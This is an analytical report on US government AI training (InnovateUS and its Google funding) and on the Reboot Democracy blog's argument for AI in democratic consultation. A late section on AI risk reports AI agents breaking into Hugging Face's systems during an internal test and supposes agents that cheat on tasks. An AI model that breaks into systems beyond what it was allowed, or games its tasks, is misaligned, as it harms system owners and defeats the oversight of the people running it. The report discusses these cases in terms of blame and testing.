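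Blake concludes that the obstacles are gaps in awareness, skill and governance, rather than the cultural resistance that people often assume. But the data cannot show that cultural resistance isn't an obstacle, because most learners chose to take a course on AI, and employees who object to AI are the least likely to sign up.

After training, learners reported more confidence, and beginners in particular found it easier to imagine practical uses for AI. Some of this could be real learning, but beginners also have the most room to rise on a rating scale, and the people who answer the second survey are not a random sample of those who answered the first.

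Suppose 100 learners rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before a course. 63 of them average 3.5 and the other 37 average 2.5, so the overall average is 3.13. If the 37 drop out and the 63 learn nothing and give the same ratings afterward, the average rises to 3.5, an apparent gain of 0.37. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the course removes this error, and the Observatory's plan includes such comparisons. These comparisons don't correct for the tendency to feel more capable right after a lesson.

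Rainie and Porumbescu are open about the limits of their data, and describe the effect on everyday work and services as the bigger question. In their post, they cite two cases from elsewhere as evidence that training matters. Pennsylvania trained 175 employees to use ChatGPT, who reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker with no AI training pasted confidential family details into ChatGPT while drafting a court report, and did not notice that the output understated signs of danger. The Pennsylvania figure combines the effects of the training and the software, as New York's does. The Australian case shows a serious risk, but one case cannot show how often training would prevent it.

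### How trainees compare with other public servants

*Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) reports on a more representative survey of 2,000 US state and local government employees, conducted in January 2025 and weighted to match the workforce. In that survey, 46% of employees used AI tools in their work, compared with about 35% of InnovateUS learners who had used generative AI at work before their first course. Learners may therefore start with less experience than their colleagues.

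The comparison is weak, however. Young's survey asked about AI in general, and its results changed with the wording of the question. Only 46% said they used AI tools in their work, but 61% chose daily, weekly or monthly when asked how often they interacted with such tools at work. That 15-point difference is larger than the gap between the two groups.

In the same survey, 42% of employees said they knew more about AI than their co-workers, and only 20% said they knew less. The two shares should be closer in a representative sample, so many employees probably overrated themselves, which makes confidence a poor measure of skill.

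A survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, published in February 2026, shows a similar gap between use and results. The research firm Public First conducted it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and Google sponsored it. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) reports that 74% of respondents used AI, but only 18% thought governments were using it "very effectively". The press release from ITIF (2026), the center's parent organization, dropped the word "very", which makes the result sound worse than it is, because the 18% excludes respondents who thought governments were using AI fairly well.

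Public First also concludes that training and clear rules lead to more confident use of AI. It reports that 91% of people in workplaces with high "empowerment" scores feel confident using AI, compared with 45% in workplaces with low scores. But confidence in using AI is one of the things the empowerment score measures, so some difference was certain.

One of its findings is more useful to Washington, DC. Where training was mandatory but felt like an afterthought, 32% of public servants still said that not knowing where to start was a barrier to using AI.

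### Google's funding

Google has an interest in the outcome of both the training and the survey. Its charity, Google.org, gave InnovateUS $2 million and then, in October 2024, another $5 million, part of which pays for students in AI for Impact. The head of Google Public Sector, the division that sells to governments, announced the second grant in *Google.org announces $15 million in AI training grants for the government workforce* (Dahut, 2024). The curriculum was to include access to Google's Career Certificates. In the survey that Google sponsored, Public First's recommendations include training staff with "trusted technology providers" and making it easier for governments to buy cloud-based AI.

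InnovateUS said in Silverman's announcement of the larger grant that it keeps "full and sole control" over its course and workshop content, without influence from funders. This claim has some support, since Washington, DC, pairs the training with Microsoft's Copilot, a competitor to Gemini, and the second part of the course is about AI's risks.

But the statement is about InnovateUS's own courses, not Google's certificates, and it predates the Observatory. Google can also benefit from a course that doesn't favor its products. If more public servants learn to use AI, governments will probably buy more of it, and Google will make some of those sales. The conflict of interest would matter most in a study of whether the training works, so researchers not paid by Google or InnovateUS should run it.

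### How to test the training

Governments have expanded AI training faster than they have measured its results. In the OECD's *Adopting and Governing AI in Government*, 32 of 36 member countries report AI training programs for government. U.S. states are "not yet systematically measuring impact" from AI, according to Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026).

A staggered rollout would be a good test of the training. Suppose a state benefits agency has 40 offices, all with the same AI assistant. Researchers randomly choose 20 offices to take the course in January, while the other 20 wait until July. Until July, the researchers track how many days each office takes to decide an application and how many decisions auditors find wrong. If the average wait falls from 30 days to 25 in the trained offices and from 30 to 27 in the others, the best estimate is that training saved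 two days, because the wait fell by three days without it.

The researchers should randomly assign offices rather than individual employees to the training, because trained employees show their colleagues what they learned. They should also count everyone in the trained offices, including those who never finish the course, or the comparison will again overrepresent the keenest learners. A course of about an hour probably has a small effect on waiting times, so a test with only a few offices might not detect it.

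Governments that adopt the course could do this at little extra cost, since they rarely need to train everyone on the same day. Washington, DC, for instance, counts its 90 days from notification, so it could have notified agencies in random order and compared those notified early with those notified late. Once every agency has taken the course, no untrained group is left for comparison.

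## The Reboot Democracy blog and its case for AI in democratic institutions

The Burnes Center makes its broader case for AI in government on the Reboot Democracy blog and in Noveck's 2026 book, *Reboot: AI and the Race to Save Democracy*. The evidence in both is mostly examples, which share the main weakness of the case reports on the center's tools in that they rarely show what would have happened without AI. Advocates also tend to choose successful examples.

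### The blog and the book

Noveck edits the blog with Dinesh, Gambrell and Elana Banin. According to Reboot Democracy, they publish analysis of how governments and communities use AI, along with case studies, interviews and criticism. Reboot Democracy also lists the blog as a partner project of InnovateUS.

The blog probably began between September 2023 and November 2024, though nobody seems to have announced its start date. It shares its name with a lecture series that started at NYU in 2018 and resumed with the Burnes Center in September 2023, according to Reboot Democracy's *Rebooting Democracy in the Age of AI*. A New Jersey report from November 2024 links to one of the blog's posts.

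Yale University Press published the book in 2026, and reviews appeared by May. The blog predates the book and makes much the same argument. An older version of the blog's "about" page gives the book a different title, *Reboot: The Race to Save Democracy with AI*, so Noveck was apparently editing the blog while she finished the book.

In fall 2025, the blog also joined the GovLab and InnovateUS in a workshop series with Danielle Allen, who directs Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation. The first session offered a nine-step checklist for consulting the public with AI, and the next covered how to match tools to purposes, according to InnovateUS's *Reboot Democracy*. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, joined Allen and Noveck for the last session. Noveck and Allen have since developed a course on the same subject, and thirty Australian federal officials attended a workshop based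 on the course in Canberra in 2026.

### The argument for Democratic AI

Noveck uses "Democratic AI" to mean tools, policies and practices that help people gather knowledge, weigh choices and act on them together. The blog contrasts it with commercial AI, which often serves profit or control. Noveck gave another reason for the term in a Route Fifty interview, *Former New Jersey official argues AI could strengthen, not weaken, democratic institutions* (2026), saying that the public needs more control over the tools themselves. She wants smaller models run by public bodies, and a public AI infrastructure alongside the commercial one.

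New Jersey's AI assistant for state employees is Democratic AI in its purpose, which is to serve the public, but it is only partly under public control. The assistant runs on state infrastructure, but an outside company supplies the language model.

Noveck first argues that governments built their procedures when information was scarce and now receive more than their staff can read. In *Why the Future of Democracy May Depend on AI*, she writes that more than 125,000 people submitted 44,000 policy ideas during the 2008 presidential transition, and that the team had no way to make sense of them. Reading them at two minutes each would have taken one person about 37 working weeks, so officials who expect that many responses have good reason not to ask for public input.

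The sorting takes much less work with AI. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, nearly 8,000 residents contributed almost 4,000 ideas and more than a million responses to them. Organizers used AI to group the ideas and find points of agreement, and the results are shaping the city's 25-year plan. In Brazil, a small Senate staff uses AI to match questions from the public to the topics of hearings. Noveck told Darrell West of the Brookings Institution in a podcast that most of the questions senators ask at hearings now come from the public (West and Noveck (2026), in *How technology can help save democracy*).

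Noveck makes a similar case for using AI to deliver services. New Jersey used AI to search its databases and found 693,000 children who were missing out on a food benefit. Los Angeles uses it to identify people likely to become homeless, so that caseworkers can call them first. Noveck reports that 86% of people in the Los Angeles program keep their housing, but without a similar group that got no call to compare them with, it is impossible to tell how many would have kept it anyway.

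Noveck concludes that public bodies must learn to use AI, because skill is replacing cost as the main limit on how well they listen. In *Listening Well*, Noveck, Biddle and Fischer argue that skilled staff, good design and regulation can manage the new risks. She also wants public investment on the scale of medical research, with an equivalent of the National Institutes of Health for democratic trust.

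The best supported part of this argument is that AI makes public input cheaper to process, but it is less clear that cost is the main reason governments don't listen. Noveck gives another reason in *Democracy has a listening problem. These AI tools could actually help*, where she writes that after the Second World War many scholars and policymakers came to see participation as destabilizing, and that institutions designed consultations largely as public relations. Cheaper summaries won't persuade officials who see participation that way to listen.

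Eric Gordon, who has spent nearly two decades helping local governments consult residents, reports the same problem from practice. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, Gordon (2026) writes that governments reliably gather people's views but are "not inclined to do anything" with them. Officials benefit politically from holding a meeting but gain little from analyzing what people said there. If Gordon is right, officials need an incentive to act on residents' views as well as the skill to listen to them.

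Some of Noveck's figures also make the crisis look worse than it is. She writes that only 2% of Americans say they trust their government, but Gordon cites a 2026 poll in which 27% said they trusted the federal government. The lower figure probably includes only people who trust it almost always. Noveck told Route Fifty that by some measures only 29 democracies remain, but her essay gives that number for *liberal* democracies, a category that excludes many countries with competitive elections.

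### Five tests for AI summaries

In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published on Reboot Democracy in August 2026, Noveck addresses a problem with her own argument. AI helps an official take in thousands of comments by summarizing them, but the summary determines which views the official sees. She proposes that AI-assisted listening meet five standards: fidelity to what people said, preserved disagreement, traceability to the evidence, contestability by the people represented, and a clear link to decisions.

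Suppose a city asks residents about moving a bus route and gets 1,000 comments. Of these, 700 support the move and 300 oppose it, including 40 from people who would lose their ride to a dialysis clinic. The software reports that residents broadly support the move.

That summary is faithful if the 700 supported the move whether or not the clinic stop was kept. Even then, it fails to preserve disagreement because it doesn't mention the clinic. Traceability would let an official click on "broadly support" and read the comments behind it. Contestability would let the 40 patients see the summary and have it corrected before the city relied on it. To link the comments to a decision, the city would have to tell residents what it was deciding and, afterward, what it did about the clinic.

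An outside reviewer could check much of this by picking comments at random and seeing whether the summary includes their points. The sample must be large enough that it is likely to include small groups. A sample of 50 comments would miss all 40 patients about one time in eight, and a sample of 100 about one time in 70. It is harder to ensure that comments influence decisions, because better software cannot make a city act on them.

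### How New Jersey's consultation measures up

New Jersey's AI Task Force, which Noveck co-chaired, consulted private-sector workers in the summer of 2024, two years before she published the tests. Governor Murphy promised that residents' voices would be "heard and used to influence our decisions", according to The GovLab's *Murphy Administration Seeks NJ Worker Input on Generative AI* (2024).

The task force asked workers what generative AI's biggest effect on the state's workforce would be over the next five years. They answered through All Our Ideas, a website that shows two statements at a time and asks visitors to choose one. About 2,200 workers made nearly 68,000 choices over three weeks, according to the *NJ AI Task Force Report*, or about 31 each. Each of the 96 statements came up about 1,400 times, which is enough for a fairly stable ranking of these workers' choices, but the task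 force notes that the workers were not a representative sample.

AI had drafted the statements. The task force used Policy Synth, an open-source toolkit from the GovLab and the Citizens Foundation, an Icelandic nonprofit. Labor economists supervised its language-model programs, which ran thousands of web searches and drew findings from hundreds of papers. Of the statements, 59 described problems and 37 described opportunities.

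The ranking reflected the workers' choices. Almost all of the top 50 statements were negative, while random choices from the same list would have put only about 31 negative statements there. But AI had already reduced the subject to 96 sentences before the public voting began, so a worry missing from the list had little chance of ranking.

The task force preserved disagreement better by also publishing a survey of public employees with a very different result. It emailed 64,000 of them and got 5,158 replies. Two-thirds of respondents expected more positive than negative changes for workers, and only a quarter feared losing jobs to AI. The questions differed and neither sample was representative, but a single summary of "workers' views" would have hidden the contrast. The private-sector ranking, however, does not show whether older and younger workers disagreed.

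Anyone could see the ranking online as it changed, but the path from the ranking to policy is harder to trace. Policy Synth generated 1,451 possible solutions to problems it had found online and another 1,101 to problems that workers had ranked highly. It refined them over several rounds and scored them with Elo ratings, according to the Citizens Foundation's *New Jersey AI Task Force* (2024). Under this system, which comes from chess, a proposal gains points when it wins a comparison with another, and gains more for beating a highly rated one. A proposal rated 200 points above its rival should win about three comparisons in four.

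People then narrowed the 2,552 proposals to 40, five for each of eight problem areas, and combined those into recommendations. The report doesn't show which of the 40 led to which recommendation. Its appendix refers to five workforce recommendations, but the workforce chapter has four. The chapter also mentions "bias audits" as one of its proposals, but none of the four recommendations includes them. The task force may have dropped a fifth recommendation late in the process.

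Experts and workshop participants could contest the AI's output and voted on it. No published account seems to describe a stage when the workers could object to how the task force used their answers.

The link to decisions is mixed. The table compares the five effects that workers ranked highest with the closest proposals in the workforce chapter.

| Effect predicted by workers | Closest workforce proposal |
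|---|---|
| Privacy law falls behind AI surveillance | None |
| Workers feel less secure in their jobs | Free AI training for all workers |
| Older workers lose work | Specialized training for older workers |
| Displaced workers struggle financially | Public accounts that pay for retraining |
| AI takes over entry-level tasks | More tech apprenticeships |

No proposal addresses the workers' highest-ranked concern, although "Privacy and Surveillance Challenges" was one of the eight problem areas. Another chapter recommends privacy protections for the state's use of AI, but these would not restrict private employers. The recommendation to help small businesses adopt generative AI addresses none of the workers' top five concerns.

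It is also hard to find a change that clearly resulted from the consultation. The Citizens Foundation's *From 2,200 Worker Voices to AI Policy* (2025) points to free AI training for public servants and a system for monitoring the labor market. But the training began in July 2024, before the consultation closed, so the workers' answers cannot have caused it. The monitoring system is more likely to have resulted from the consultation, but it was still in development in May 2025.

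According to Central News, Noveck told an Australian audience that California's online consultation program, Engaged California, had produced 19 proposals from public feedback and that five were being implemented. New Jersey could publish a similarly clear list of what became of each of the workers' main concerns.

### Objections and replies

Making participation easier helps organized interests as well as ordinary residents. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) warns that AI now helps campaigns and interest groups write ballot proposals, collect signatures and sway voters. Signature requirements work partly because signatures take effort to collect. If AI does most of that work, 100,000 signatures are weaker evidence that many people care about a proposal.

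Noveck cites the 22 million comments that the Federal Communications Commission received on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, as proof that agencies need help reading comments. But New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. An AI summary could have represented every comment accurately and still misled the commission about public opinion. Noveck's tests would be stronger with a sixth that asks whether the comments come from real people.

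Noveck has a partial answer in the Brazilian Senate, where citizens can propose bills but senators still decide whether to pass them. Many AI-written proposals would waste the staff's time without changing the law. A ballot initiative lacks that safeguard because voters can adopt it directly. Noveck told West that deepfakes have not had much effect on how people vote, and that helpful uses of AI deserve more attention. Those comments don't address Altman's concern about who can afford to put a question on the ballot.

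In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, for good or ill. Los Angeles uses AI predictions to offer help to people at risk of losing their homes, but a landlord could use the same predictions to refuse to rent to them. Similarly, a government could use AI to summarize a million public comments or to search them for its critics.

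Noveck largely agrees about companies. She told Route Fifty that a few very wealthy firms now control the technology with little public oversight, and her remedy is public infrastructure. Public infrastructure would reduce companies' power but could increase that of governments, including ones that want to weaken democracy. Public control therefore also needs courts, legislatures and independent auditors that can stop officials from misusing the tools.

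In *Can AI save democracy?*, a review of the book, Cory Alpert (2026) argues that Noveck has misdiagnosed the crisis. In Alpert's view, democracy suffers from a loss of trust that better information processing cannot restore. Alpert reasons that people accept decisions because they took part in making them, so even a better bus route picked by an algorithm is "still a bus route nobody asked for." Alpert also objects to a passage in which AI avatars of voters and representatives debate on their behalf.

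The bus route criticism is fair to the service examples, in which officials use AI on people's behalf, but less fair to Bowling Green or Brazil, where residents supply the ideas. Noveck also insists on linking input to decisions, which is close to Alpert's own view of legitimacy. She and Alpert differ mainly on whether people will trust a government more once it listens better. A city could test this by surveying residents before and after a consultation and comparing the change in trust with the change in similar cities that didn't hold one.

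### The blog's view of AI risk

Anirudh Dinesh, the center's chief technology officer, argues that AI companies make their products sound more mysterious than they are. His Reboot Democracy post of September 30, 2026, *The Halitosis of Our Times*, compares the companies to the makers of Listerine, who sold mouthwash in the 1920s by giving bad breath a frightening medical name. Companies that describe AI agents as going "rogue" or "scheming", he writes, present engineering failures as science fiction and profit from the alarm. In his view, AI systems have no agency, and the risks come from human actions, bad governance and missing safeguards.

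Dinesh's main example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its AI agents broke into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face during an internal test. He attributes the incident to a series of poor human decisions, and says almost all the incidents companies had disclosed in recent weeks had similar causes.

He is right that people choose the conditions in which an AI agent runs, and that talk of rogue machines can distract from those choices. But a company's account of an incident isn't false just because the company has an interest in selling fear. "Agency" also has more than one meaning. AI agents may have no wishes of their own, but they choose steps that no person specified to reach a goal, and those choices can cause harm whatever people call them.

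The choice of model can matter too. Suppose a tester gives two AI agents, built on different models, the same tasks under the same conditions, and one cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 60%. The conditions alone could not explain that difference.

Dinesh would probably reply that training is also a human choice, so the company that trained the worse model is responsible for how it behaves. That is a good answer about blame, but it leaves a practical problem. Developers often learn how a model behaves only by testing it, and a state agency that buys the model had no say in its training. So the agency needs to test the model as well as secure the system around it.

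Noveck's views overlap with Dinesh's. She told Route Fifty that AI "is not as autonomous as we are led to believe", and that warnings about its dangers often come from the people who make it, as a distraction from more urgent issues. But she told West that the behavior of AI tools can change over time, depending on the underlying model, and that agencies need to keep testing them. Her August post treats AI summaries as a risk even when nobody intends harm. She also worries about addiction, political manipulation and job losses.

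Neither the blog nor the Burnes Center seems to have published a common position on AI risk. Dinesh's claim that AI systems have no agency seems to be his own view, though the blog's editor shares some of his skepticism.

In an interview with Route Fifty, Noveck took neither side on proposals in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. She said the debate over a moratorium focuses too narrowly on the safety of models and the data behind them, and she put more hope in states buying and building AI together. A state can require a supplier, in its contract, to protect residents' data or submit to outside testing. Such terms might survive a federal ban on state AI laws, depending on how Congress worded it, but they would not protect workers whose employers don't sell to the state.
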